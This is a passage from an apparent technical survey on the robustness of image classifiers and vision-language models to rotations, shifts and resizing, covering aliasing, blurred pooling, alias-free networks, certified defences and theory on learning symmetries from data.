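The MIT researchers also tested networks that had already been trained to resist small changes to pixels. In this adversarial training, a program searches for the change to each picture that most raises the loss, with a small limit on how much any one pixel may change, and the network then trains on the altered picture. When the test pictures were rotated and shifted, these networks had a worst-case accuracy of 6.0% on CIFAR-10, hardly better than the standard network's 2.8%, and 1.2% on MNIST, far worse than the standard network's 26.0%.

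The training gave so little protection because it limited how much each pixel could change. Moving a black stroke by one pixel turns some pixels completely from ink to paper, a much larger change than any in training. This limit doesn't explain why the MNIST network became worse, mainly on shifts. Shifts alone reduced its worst-case accuracy to 34.1%, compared with 89.8% for the standard network, while the two networks did about equally well on rotations alone. When the group combined pixel noise with rotations and shifts, the losses of accuracy roughly added up, which suggests that these weaknesses are largely separate.

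### Training on transformed pictures and voting

The obvious remedy is data augmentation with random rotations and shifts from the allowed range. Engstrom and colleagues compared it with two further measures, and obtained these worst-case accuracies on the full grid:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Random augmentation | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
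| Training on the worst of ten | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |
| Worst of ten, plus a vote | 97.0% | 77.3% | 56.5% |

Training on randomly rotated and shifted images almost solved the problem for digits but did very little for ImageNet, where it also lowered accuracy on untransformed photographs from 76.0% to 66.0%. The ImageNet network's worst-case accuracy rose slightly for rotations alone but fell from 60.4% to 45.7% for shifts alone. Standard training on photographs already includes random crops, and without them the network's worst-case accuracy was only 16.5%.

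The network often already labels a randomly transformed picture correctly, and can then learn little from it. Engstrom and colleagues therefore drew ten random transformations of each training picture, ran the network on all ten and trained it only on the one with the highest loss. This took about six times as long as standard training, whereas searching the whole grid at every step would have taken hundreds of times as long. Worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was 20 points higher than with random augmentation, and accuracy on untransformed photographs stayed at 76.1%.

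Kanbak and colleagues had found a similar advantage for hard examples. They took a ResNet already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it for one extra pass on pictures that ManiFool had transformed to change the network's label. The average distance needed to fool the network rose from 1.13 to 1.78. Randomly transformed pictures of comparable distance raised it to 1.55, and another pass through the original pictures left it almost unchanged, at 1.10.

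The vote requires no change to the training. When a picture arrives, the program makes several copies, each turned by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5% of the picture's size, and returns the label that the network gives most often. This raised the standard ImageNet network's worst-case accuracy from 31.4% to 40.2%, but lowered the standard MNIST network's from 26.0% to 18.8%. Voting helps only if the network labels most of the copies correctly. The MNIST network probably fails to do so because, when a digit already leans by 30°, half of its copies lean further, by up to 45°, which is well beyond what the network can read.

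Training over a wider range should reduce this problem, and the results for digits are consistent with this. With worst-of-ten training on angles up to 40° and slightly larger shifts, the vote gave a worst-case accuracy of 98.5% on MNIST and 81.5% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, worst-case accuracy stayed at about 56% even with the remedies combined, nearly 20 points below accuracy on untransformed photographs.

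### Everyday risk

Worst-case figures arguably exaggerate the danger in ordinary use, because a digit on a cheque arrives at one angle, while the worst-case test tries 775 versions of it in search of one the machine misreads. Accuracy on random transformations is a better guide to everyday errors, though it is probably still too pessimistic for handwriting because it treats a tilt of 28° as being as likely as a tilt of 2°.

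Even one random transformation raised the error rate from 0.7% to 5.8% on MNIST and from 7.4% to 39.1% on CIFAR-10. Worst-case accuracy also matters when someone wants the classifier to fail. An attacker only needs to be able to submit a picture and read the label, and on CIFAR-10 ten random attempts were enough to produce an error for 80% of the pictures. A camera filming an object from a slowly changing angle may also encounter some of the rotations and shifts that cause errors by accident.

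The worst case also shows something about what a network has learned. A network that recognises a frog at 10° and 14° but not at 12° has not learned that tilt is irrelevant to whether something is a frog, even if its average accuracy is high.

### Skew and scaling

Engstrom and colleagues did not test skew or scaling. Mu and Gilmer (2019), two researchers at Google, included both in *MNIST-C*, a set of 15 distortions of the MNIST test digits that also includes rotation, shifts, blur and fog. They made each distortion strong enough that networks did worse but the digits stayed readable, and they judged readability themselves by looking at the pictures. They did not search for the worst case, so their results are comparable in kind to the MIT group's results for random rotations and shifts.

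A simple CNN trained on ordinary digits had an error rate of 0.8% on the undistorted test set. The table shows its error rates on the four affine distortions, before and after further training.

| Distortion | Ordinary training | Further training on 30 other distortions | Further training on this distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skew | 2.3% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| Scaling | 4.0% | 14.6% | 0.6% |
| Rotation | 6.3% | 5.7% | 0.9% |
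| Shift | 43.7% | 12.6% | 0.9% |

Skew caused the fewest errors, although it still tripled the error rate. This does not prove that networks tolerate skew better than rotation, because Mu and Gilmer chose the strength of each. The error rate for shifts also depends on the strength chosen. In the MIT experiments, random shifts of up to 3 pixels produced an error rate of only 1.4%, but that network averaged its last feature maps over all positions, which makes a digit's position matter less.

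The network learned to handle any one distortion almost perfectly when trained on it. Training on other distortions helped much less. When Mu and Gilmer trained the network on 30 of their 31 distortions and tested it on the one left out, average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Training on skewed, rotated and shifted digits made the network considerably worse at recognizing scaled ones. A programmer who uses augmentation therefore has to anticipate each kind of change, and even then the network may not tolerate those changes in unfamiliar pictures.

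Mu and Gilmer also tested three networks trained against pixel noise. Over the whole set of distortions, all three made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary network. For scaled digits, their error rates were between 8% and 14%, compared with 4% for the ordinary network. One explanation, which Mu and Gilmer take from earlier work, is that such training on MNIST teaches a network to round each pixel to black or white. Rounding removes faint noise but can't correct the position of a displaced stroke.

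### Guarantees over a continuous range of angles

A grid search can't prove that a network is safe, because a digit that passes at 6° and 8° might fail at 7°. Certified defences aim to prove that no angle in a range changes the label. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, explain that interpolation makes this difficult, because turning a picture by 15° twice gives slightly different pixels from turning it by 30° once, so a proof can't just add angles. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, avoid this problem by measuring the change in the pixels. Their classifier adds random noise to many copies of a picture and returns the most frequent label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the top label has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂. Then no change to the picture smaller than R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁)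 − Φ⁻¹(p₂)) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.64, which is less than the effect of turning a single white pixel black. The method therefore needs many closely spaced angles (556 in one example on CIFAR-10). It then calculates an upper limit on how far a picture at any angle in between can differ from the nearest sampled one. If that limit is below R and the label is the same at every sampled angle, the label is the same across the whole range.

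Li and colleagues certified correct labels for 97.4% of MNIST digits at all angles up to 50° in either direction. For angles up to 30°, they certified 63.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 30.4% of ImageNet pictures. The best earlier method they list for rotation could guarantee at most 49.4% on CIFAR-10. For scaling by up to 30%, the figures were 97.2% on MNIST, 58.8% on CIFAR-10 and 26.4% on ImageNet. Each result comes from 500 test pictures and covers rotation or scaling alone, without the shifts that made the MIT grid so damaging. The method estimates probabilities by sampling, so there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong. Under the strongest scaling attacks that Li and colleagues tried on ImageNet, the certifiable network labelled 36.4% of the photographs correctly, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary network.

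### Repeating the test on vision-language models

The networks in these experiments are now old, but more recent tests applied similar changes to vision-language models (VLMs), which take a picture and a question and answer in words. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) turned photographs by 30° in each direction, enlarging the frame so nothing was cut off. They also shifted photographs sideways by up to 16 pixels and shrank them to 90% of their size. They counted changed answers, whether or not the original answer was right.

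Rotation changed 8% of the answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. For 15% of the questions, at least one of the two rotations changed the answer. The maximum possible was about 16%, so the clockwise and anticlockwise turns must have affected mostly different pictures. Sideways shifts and shrinking each changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers too. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave similar results. Among smaller models with downloadable weights, rotation changed between 7% and 16% of answers.

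Some of these changes may be correct, because the answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?" can depend on how the photograph is turned. Rosenfeld and colleagues separated such questions from the rest and turned the photographs through the full circle. The orientation-dependent answers changed more often, but a considerable number of the others changed too. Text seems especially vulnerable. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, changed 13% of its answers about scanned documents when the documents were turned by 30°, compared with 7% for a general set of photographs.

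In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the same test on newer models, including several sizes of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. Turning the picture by 30° changed 12% of the smallest Qwen3-VL's answers to multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy fell much less, from 61.7% to about 59.8%, because many changes replaced one wrong answer with another or corrected a mistake. Larger models were usually more accurate, but they were not more consistent.

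A loss of two points is small compared with the 17 points the CIFAR-10 network lost under random rotations alone, although answering multiple-choice questions and labeling images are different tasks. Neither group searched a fine grid or combined rotations with shifts, so the worst-case accuracy of these models could be much lower than either group reported.

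## One-pixel shifts and resizings: sampling inside the network

The MIT researchers searched many versions of each picture for one that the network would misclassify. Azulay and Weiss instead moved or resized each photograph by a single pixel and counted how often the network's label changed. One network's label changed for nearly three in ten photographs. Subsampling, the step at which a network keeps only some of the values in a feature map, explains much of this sensitivity.

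### The one-pixel tests

Azulay and Weiss tested six ImageNet-trained CNNs from the Keras and PyTorch libraries, each on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. These networks take inputs of a fixed size, typically 224 by 224 pixels, but photographs come in many sizes. There are therefore several ways to make two inputs that differ by one pixel, and Azulay and Weiss used four of them.

In the crop test, they cut a random square out of the photograph and resized it to fit the network, then moved the square one pixel diagonally and cropped and resized again. In the black-frame test, they shrank the whole photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it at a random spot in a black frame, and moved it one pixel. A third test replaced the black with colours blended from nearby parts of the photograph. In the fourth, they kept the photograph in place but enlarged it by one pixel, for example from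 100 by 100 to 101 by 101.

The table shows how often the label changed in two of these tests.

| Network | Crop moved by one pixel | Photograph moved by one pixel in a black frame |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6% | 18% |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 7% | 19% |

Enlarging a small embedded photograph by one pixel had a similar effect to moving it, and changed the label about 30% of the time for the more modern Keras networks. The rates for the two versions of ResNet50 differ by a factor of two on crops, so the rate depends on implementation or training as well as design. Near-ties between two labels do not explain all the changes, because in the black frame the probability that ResNet50 assigned to its original label moved by about 9 percentage points on average.

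The networks had never trained on small photographs in black frames, which could have inflated the rate. Azulay and Weiss tested this by varying the size of the embedded photograph. When it nearly filled the frame, the rate fell from about 30% to about 10%. They attribute the difference to the narrow range of sizes and positions in the training photographs. The crop results are a better guide to ordinary use because the networks had trained on crops of this kind. But even a rate of 5% is puzzling, because the output of each layer is supposed to shift with the image.

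### How subsampling loses a feature

Suppose a detector responds only when a certain feature, such as the end of a stroke, is exactly at its centre. If the feature is at position 2, one row of the detector's feature map has a 1 at position 2 and 0 everywhere else. Moving the picture one pixel to the right moves the 1 to position 3, but the row still sums to 1. Many modern networks end with global average pooling, which averages each of the last feature maps over all positions, so if the sums stay the same, the label does too.

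Suppose the next layer has a stride of 2 and keeps only the even positions. It keeps the 1 at position 2 but discards the 1 at position 3, so the sum falls from 1 to 0 and the feature is lost. The table shows both versions of the row, first without a blur and then with one that replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour.

| Step | Feature at position 2 | Feature at position 3 |
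|---|---|---|
| Response at positions 1 to 5 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Even positions only | 1, 0 (sum 1) | 0, 0 (sum 0) |
| Response after blurring | ¼, ½, ¼, 0, 0 | 0, ¼, ½, ¼, 0 |
| Even positions after blurring | ½, 0 (sum ½) | ¼, ¼ (sum ½) |
| The same, less 0.3, with negatives set to 0 | 0.2, 0 (sum 0.2) | 0, 0 (sum 0) |

A shift of two pixels would have done no harm even without the blur, because the 1 would have landed on position 4. Subsampling causes no error when the shift is a multiple of the stride, but the strides of successive layers multiply. Azulay and Weiss report that InceptionResNetV2, another of their networks, has a combined stride of 60 pixels in each direction, so exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

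Any row of values is a sum of waves. According to the Shannon–Nyquist sampling theorem, samples of the row capture everything between them if there are more than two samples for each cycle of the finest wave. With a stride of 2, the finest wave must therefore take more than four pixels per cycle. The pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 repeats every two pixels, so it is too fine. Its even positions are either all 1 or all 0, depending on where the pattern starts, so the stripes turn into a uniform patch, an effect called aliasing. An isolated 1 contains waves of every frequency, and the blur weakens the ones that are too fine before the layer discards any values.

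Azulay and Weiss prove that a network meeting this condition gives the same result wherever the picture is. They call a feature map r "shiftable" if its value at any position x is a fixed weighted sum of the samples:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ)·r(xᵢ)

Here the xᵢ are the positions that the layer keeps, and B supplies the weights. Adding up both sides over every position x gives

Σₓ r(x) = K·Σᵢ r(xᵢ), where K = Σₓ B(x − xᵢ)

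K is the same for every sample. Leaving aside the borders, shifting the picture only moves the values of r around, so it cannot change the sum on the left or the sum of the samples on the right, which global pooling uses. The individual samples can still change, for example from ½ and 0 to ¼ and ¼.

Resizing fits the same account because it is close to a shift within any small part of the picture. If a photograph is widened from 100 to 101 pixels with its left edge fixed, the right edge moves by one pixel and the middle by half a pixel. Azulay and Weiss extend their proof to transformations that move each region by its own amount, provided that everything a detector responds to lies within one region. Slight rotations are similar, since a 1° turn moves a point by about one pixel if it is 57 pixels from the centre. Larger rotations are a different problem because they also change the direction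 of every stroke, which blurring does not correct.

Two experiments support this explanation. Azulay and Weiss trained simple classifiers on the intermediate layers of their networks. Classifiers that used the early layers changed their label after fewer than 5% of one-pixel shifts, and the rate rose with depth, as more strides took effect. They also trained a small CNN on CIFAR-10 without subsampling. It was perfectly invariant to shifts, even for pictures of a size it had never trained on, and about as accurate (roughly 80%) as a similar network with subsampling. But without subsampling, every layer has to process full-size feature maps, which takes too much computation for large photographs.

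### Why nonlinear steps undo the blur

Blurring before each stride would solve the problem in a network made only of weighted sums. But networks also apply a nonlinear function to each value, because a stack of weighted sums can do no more than a single one. The most common such function, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. With a learned offset, it acts as a threshold.

The last row of the table shows the effect of a threshold of 0.3. The two blurred rows had equal sums, but ½ exceeds the threshold and ¼ does not, so the sums become 0.2 and 0. In terms of waves, ReLU cuts off a smooth curve at zero and leaves a sharp corner, which only very fine waves can form. The subsampled map has too few positions to represent these waves, so they cause aliasing again. Azulay and Weiss show that this can happen even after an ideal blur, which removes every wave above the limit and leaves the rest untouched.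 Whether it happens in a given network depends on the network's learned weights and thresholds.

### Blurred pooling

Early networks such as LeNet-5 used average pooling, which blurs mildly. Designers later switched to max pooling because it gave better accuracy. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) showed that a network can combine max pooling with blurring. Max pooling amounts to taking the larger of each pair of neighbours and then keeping every second result, and Zhang added a blur between these two steps.

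His example is the repeating row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Ordinary max pooling turns it into 0, 1, 0, 1, but shifting the row by one position changes the result to 1, 1, 1, 1. With the blur, the two results are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer to each other and have equal sums.

Zhang measured consistency by giving a network the same image at two random positions, which usually differed by many pixels. On ImageNet, his strongest blur raised ResNet50's consistency from 89.2% to 91.3%. Doubling the number of layers without blurring raised it only to 89.8%. The blur also raised accuracy, from 76.2% to 77.0%, which was surprising because blurring discards information.

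The effect was larger on CIFAR-10, where the same blur raised a VGG network's consistency from 88.1% to 96.3% when the network was trained without shifted copies of the pictures. With shifted copies, consistency rose from 96.6% to 98.4%, but accuracy fell by 0.6 points. When Zhang let the network adjust the blur during training, consistency fell to 97.3%. Ordinary training rewards correct labels but does not separately reward consistency.

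Blurring also helped a little with other transformations. Zhang used short clips in which a photograph gradually rotated or changed size, and counted how often the network's label changed between consecutive frames. The rate for ResNet50 fell from 6.8% to 5.7% for rotation and from 11.3% to 9.5% for scaling.

When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's ImageNet networks, the improvement was modest. Moving a small embedded photograph by one pixel still changed the label about 15% of the time. Results on small pictures are mixed too. In *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021), blurring always made networks for MNIST digits more tolerant of shifts, but on CIFAR-10 it made a network without subsampling much less tolerant.

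### Choosing which positions to keep

A layer with a stride of 2 can keep either the even or the odd positions in a row, which gives four possible grids in an image. Ordinary networks always keep the same grid. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) proposed adaptive polyphase sampling, which computes the sum of squares on each grid and keeps the grid with the largest sum. In the example above, the layer would keep the even positions for the original row and the odd ones for the shifted row, so the 1 would survive in both cases. Because the two outputs are identical apart from a possible shift, the thresholds in later layers have the same effect on both.

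The consistency of an 18-layer ResNet rose from 90.9% to 100% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.4% to 100% on ImageNet. Its accuracy rose by about two points on both. The network was perfectly consistent before training because its consistency comes from the arithmetic, not the weights.

Chaman and Dokmanić then flipped the CIFAR-10 test pictures top to bottom, which made them unlike anything in the training set. Their network's consistency stayed at 100%, while that of a network trained on shifted copies fell from 97.8% to 84.9% and that of one with blurred pooling fell from 98.2% to 89.2%. Azulay and Weiss describe this difference between full and partial invariance. But the network's accuracy on the flipped pictures was only 45%, about the same as that of the other two.

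The perfect scores apply to cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the picture re-enter on the other. Researchers like these shifts because they lose no content, so any change in the output must come from the network. When Chaman and Dokmanić used shifts that pushed part of a CIFAR-10 picture out of the frame, consistency was 95.1% with adaptive sampling and 90.8% without. Every convolution mixes neighbouring positions, so a difference at the edge spreads inwards layer by layer.

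### Alias-free networks

Cameras and scanners seldom move by a whole number of pixels. A shift of half a pixel gives every pixel a new value, so no choice of grid recovers the old ones. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) returned to blurring and changed the nonlinear step. ReLU can create arbitrarily fine waves, whereas squaring a wave at most doubles its highest frequency.

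Their network therefore replaces the usual nonlinear function with a quadratic one whose coefficients it learns. It enlarges the feature map before applying the function, to make room for the finer waves, then removes waves too fine for the original grid and shrinks the map back. They prove that the network's output stays the same under any cyclic shift, including fractions of a pixel, as long as the shifted picture comes from ideal interpolation.

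In a vision transformer, the main loss occurs at the first step, which cuts the picture into patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, this is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 16, and a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) replaces this step with several smaller ones, each with a blur. It also removes the position codes and uses attention that compares feature channels instead of patches. To compare two channels, the network multiplies their values at each position and adds up the products. A shift moves both channels together, so the total does not change.

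They applied this to XCiT-Small, a transformer that already used this kind of attention, and compared the result with the original model and with a version that used adaptive sampling. In the table, all shifts are cyclic. Worst-case accuracy is measured over 169 positions, half a pixel apart and up to three pixels from the centre in each direction.

| Version | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts | Worst-case accuracy |
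|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 71.3% |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 78.2% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.1% |

The alias-free version falls just short of 100% because Michaeli and Soudry kept a standard nonlinear function. They kept it because quadratic and cubic ones had lowered the accuracy of a smaller model from 70.4% to 65.8%. The drawback of the alias-free version is that training took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the original on the same eight graphics processors.

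### Realistic shifts

When a camera turns slightly, part of the scene leaves the picture on one side and a new part enters on the other. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by resizing photographs to 256 by 256 pixels and moving a 224-by-224-pixel window within them. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the main object stayed inside the window wherever it moved.

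For each network, they checked whether any one-pixel shift changed the label. They also looked at the embedding, the network's internal representation of a picture as a list of several hundred or more numbers, which other programs often use as input. They searched about 1,300 photographs of the same category for the one with the most similar embedding, and checked whether any one-pixel shift changed which photograph matched best.

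The networks included DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels, and the alias-free CNN of Michaeli and colleagues. The last row of the table shows Shifman and Weiss's proposed remedy.

| Network | Accuracy | Label unchanged by any one-pixel shift | Nearest neighbour unchanged by any one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.7% | 86.5% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L (a newer CNN) | 83.5% | 94.4% | 65.6% |
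| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 93.5% | 62.4% |
| Alias-free CNN | 74.9% | 97.3% | 89.8% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4% | 98.8% | 95.1% |

With DINOv2, a one-pixel shift could change the nearest neighbour for about 38% of the photographs, but the label for under 7%. A shift chosen at random changed the nearest neighbour for 15% and the label for 2.4%.

These two measures differ so much because a label changes only when the embedding crosses the boundary between two categories, and most photographs are far from any boundary. The nearest neighbour changes as soon as two of the 1,300 candidates swap places. The candidates all belong to the same category, so the two nearest are often almost equally close. If their distances are 0.500 and 0.502, a tiny movement of the embedding can reverse their order. A new neighbour shows that the embedding has moved, but not that it has moved far. Shifman and Weiss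 prefer this stricter measure because a program built on the embedding may rely on details that don't affect the label. Their argument is fair for a program that searches for similar images, but the label is the better guide for one that names a digit.

The alias-free CNN did better than the others on both measures. Its nearest neighbour was guaranteed not to change under cyclic shifts of one pixel, but it changed for about 10% of the photographs when a single row or column of new pixels entered at the edge. Despite being trained on two billion captioned images, OpenCLIP kept its label for only 85.4% of the photographs, slightly fewer than ResNet50. This may be partly because Shifman and Weiss took OpenCLIP's labels from the most similar training pictures instead of training a classifier for it.

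*What DINO saw* (2026) reports more favourable results from a later test of DINOv2. The test used a simple program trained to mark the objects in a photograph from DINOv2's features. Shifting the photographs cyclically reduced the overlap between the marked and correct regions only from 0.762 to 0.760, whereas a quarter turn reduced it to 0.456. The paper suggests that a program with enough training data learns to ignore the traces of position in the features, and that problems arise when data are scarce. However, cyclic shifts are the easier kind, and marking regions does not depend on near-ties as a nearest-neighbour search does.

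### Selecting the same crop every time

Shifman and Weiss's remedy changes the network's input rather than the network itself. A program scores every 140-by-140-pixel window in the picture and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. If the camera moves by one pixel, nearly all the same windows are still in view, so the same one usually scores highest and the network receives exactly the same pixels.

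Counting windows shows how often this must work. A picture 224 pixels wide has room for a 140-pixel window in 85 positions along each side. The picture and its eight one-pixel shifts together contain 87 × 87 different windows, of which 83 × 83 appear in all nine versions. If every window is equally likely to win, the winner is one of these shared windows with a probability of (83/87)², or about 91%. When it is, any network gives the same output for all nine versions. In practice the results are better, because a good network often gives two different windows the same label.

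The same window only has to get the same score each time, so the score does not have to locate the object. A score based on multiplying the pixels by a fixed set of random numbers worked almost as well as one designed to find prominent regions.

Crop selection lowered DINOv2's accuracy by 1.7 points, since the network receives only 39% of the picture's area. It lowered ConvNeXt-L's by 4.5 points. The protection also weakens as shifts get larger. With shifts of up to nine pixels, DINOv2 kept its label for 89.5% of the photographs with crop selection and 84.2% without. The method handles only whole-pixel shifts. It has no comparable guarantee for resizing or rotation, because after a picture is resized or rotated, no window contains exactly the same pixels as before.

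### Shifts and resizing in vision-language models

The two studies of vision-language models described earlier also included small cyclic shifts. Rosenfeld and colleagues tried eight sideways shifts of each picture. At least one of these shifts changed GPT-4o's answer to 19% of the questions and Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer to 17%. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies, and a two-pixel shift changed its answer from "yes" to "no".

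Shifts affected 31% of that model's answers about the number of objects and 31% of its answers about text in the picture, but only 14% of those about the scene as a whole. Counting and reading both depend on small details, which aliasing would damage, but Rosenfeld and colleagues did not test whether aliasing was the cause.

The effect of resizing depends on how a model prepares its input. Shrinking the picture to 90% of its size changed 8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers but only 2% of LLaVA-1.5's. LLaVA-1.5 first converts every picture to 336 by 336 pixels, which probably undoes most of the change. Adding a border around the shrunken picture to keep the outer dimensions the same prevented this, and 5% of LLaVA-1.5's answers changed.

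Wani and colleagues found similar rates in a newer model, the smallest Qwen3-VL. Shifts changed 6.2% of its answers, and at least one shift changed the answer for 16.8% of the pictures. As with rotation, accuracy changed much less, because 694 correct answers became wrong while 618 wrong ones became correct. On average, the model's internal description of the picture and answer moved by only 4% of the typical distance between unrelated pictures. For many of the answers that changed, the model had probably given competing answers nearly equal probability before the shift.

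Rosenfeld and colleagues' results partly support this. Qwen2.5-VL-7B tended to be more confident about the answers that stayed the same, and 88% of the answers that held through every change to the picture were correct, compared with 79% overall. But in the butterfly example, the probability of "yes" swung widely from one shift to the next, so it was not a near-tie. They also used the instability to predict which of a larger model's answers were correct. By recording which answers changed in small, freely available models, they could pick out 40% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers with 92% precision, compared with only 21% at the same precision using Gemini's own confidence.

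## Rotations learned from nine digits and tested on the tenth

Better sampling helps with small shifts but does little for large rotations. For these, programmers have mostly relied on data augmentation, which has long been used in handwriting recognition. In 1998, LeCun and colleagues added 540,000 randomly shifted, resized, squeezed and skewed digits to the 60,000 in the MNIST training set, and LeNet-5's error rate fell from 0.95% to 0.8%. Five years later, Simard and colleagues reached 0.4% with a CNN and elastic distortions.

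In both cases, all ten digits received the same distortions. We therefore can't tell from the low error rates whether a network learns that tilt doesn't change a digit's identity, or only learns what each digit looks like when tilted. To distinguish these, an experimenter has to leave some poses of one digit out of training but include them for the others. People seem to manage the equivalent task, since participants in Eley's experiment could recognise newly learned symbols at any orientation.

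### Hiding one pose of one digit

In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) made several copies of every MNIST digit, rotated in equal steps around the full circle (45° steps for eight copies, for example). They trained a network on nine of the digits at every angle and on the tenth, such as 5, at every angle except upright. The network then had to label the upright fives.

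They repeated this with each of the ten digits in turn and with three types of network: a CNN, a small vision transformer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An MLP connects every pixel to every unit of its first layer, so its design contains no information about which pixels are neighbours.

With eight angles, all three networks labelled new digits in familiar poses about as accurately as the training digits, but they did considerably worse on the hidden pose. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, but adding angles did, and with enough of them all three networks labelled the hidden pose correctly.

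The networks could have improved without learning about rotation. With eight angles, the nearest fives in the training set are 45° from upright, but with 36 angles they are 10° away, so an upright 5 looks much like a training picture with the right label. Accuracy also rose gradually as Perin and Deny added angles, with no sudden jump to suggest that a network had discovered a general rule.

The test is unfair to 6 and 9. When the upright sixes are missing, the training set still contains upside-down nines labelled 9, and many of these look like an upright 6. But this affects only two of the ten digits, so it can account for at most 20 percentage points of the average loss.

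### Labelling by similarity

Perin and Deny explain the failure with kernel regression, an older method that predicts the label of a new picture from its similarity to the training pictures. A kernel is a formula that gives a similarity score, k(x, x′), for any two pictures. A common choice gives 1 for identical pictures and falls towards 0 as the pixel distance between them grows. The prediction for a new picture x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training pictures xᵢ:

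f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ·k(x, xᵢ)

The program chooses the weights aᵢ so that the formula gives the correct label for every training picture.

Suppose there are two poses of a 5, labelled +1, and two poses of a 3, labelled −1. Two poses of the same digit have similarity s, and a 5 and a 3 have similarity b. One 5 is missing from the training set. If s is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the weights that reproduce the three known labels are 3.14 for the remaining 5 and −2.14 for each 3. The prediction for the missing 5 is 0.2 × 3.14 − 2 × 0.5 × 2.14, or −1.51. This is negative, so the program labels it a 3. The table compares this with two other cases.

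| Similarity between poses of one digit (s) | Similarity between a 5 and a 3 (b) | Prediction for the missing 5 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −1.51 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.05 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.57 | 5 |

In the second case the two digits look less alike, and in the third the two poses are closer together, as they would be with smaller steps between angles. Either change corrects the label. The program has both poses of the 3 in all three cases, but the formula can't use them to calculate how the same turn would change a 5.

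Very wide neural networks also work like this, though not obviously. Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that as a network's layers become infinitely wide, each weight barely changes during training. If training minimises the squared error, the network ends up making the same predictions as kernel regression, with a kernel that depends on the network's architecture and stays fixed throughout training.

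For an MLP, the similarity of two equally bright pictures depends only on the sum of the products of pixels in the same position. Perin and Deny point out that, by this measure, an upside-down 4 may be closer to a 6 than to an upright 4.

### The condition for success

The example has only two poses of each digit, but Perin and Deny derive a formula for any number. Arrange N poses of one digit and N of another alternately around a ring, and suppose that the similarity of two pictures depends only on how many places apart they are. A Fourier transform then splits the similarities into 2N waves with strengths λ. If one picture is missing, the size of the error in its predicted label is

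ε = (1/λ_N) / ⟨1/λ⟩

Here λ_N is the strength of the fastest wave, which changes sign at every place on the ring, as the labels do. The denominator is the average of 1/λ over all the waves. The prediction is the correct label multiplied by 1 − ε, so the program labels the picture correctly if ε is less than 1.

In the first case in the table, the four strengths are 2.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. The fastest wave's strength is 0.2, which is a picture's total similarity to its own class, including itself, minus its total similarity to the other class (1 + 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.5). So 1/λ_N is 5, the average of the four inverses is 1.99, and their ratio, ε, is 2.51. The prediction is 1 − 2.51 = −1.51, as before.

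The error is small if the digits are easy to tell apart, because this increases λ_N. It is also small if the poses are close together. Neighbouring pictures are then nearly identical, so many of the waves have strengths close to zero and the average of 1/λ becomes very large. Both conditions concern how close the pictures are to one another, and neither requires the network to detect that the two digits turn in the same way. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that is not part of their architecture.

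A symmetry built into the architecture is a special case. If a CNN without subsampling averages its last feature maps over all positions, its kernel gives all shifted copies of a picture exactly the same similarity. Some of the strengths are then zero, so the denominator is infinite and the error is zero. The network can therefore label a digit in a position where it has never seen that digit. A CNN whose last layer has separate weights for each position has no such guarantee for shifts, and neither type has one for rotation.

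### Assumptions of the theory

Real networks have finite width, and their kernels change during training, especially in the first few passes through the data. Perin and Deny accept that a network learning new features in this way might sometimes learn a symmetry too. Still, their formula matched the behaviour of ordinary trained MLPs fairly well on pairs of rotated digits.

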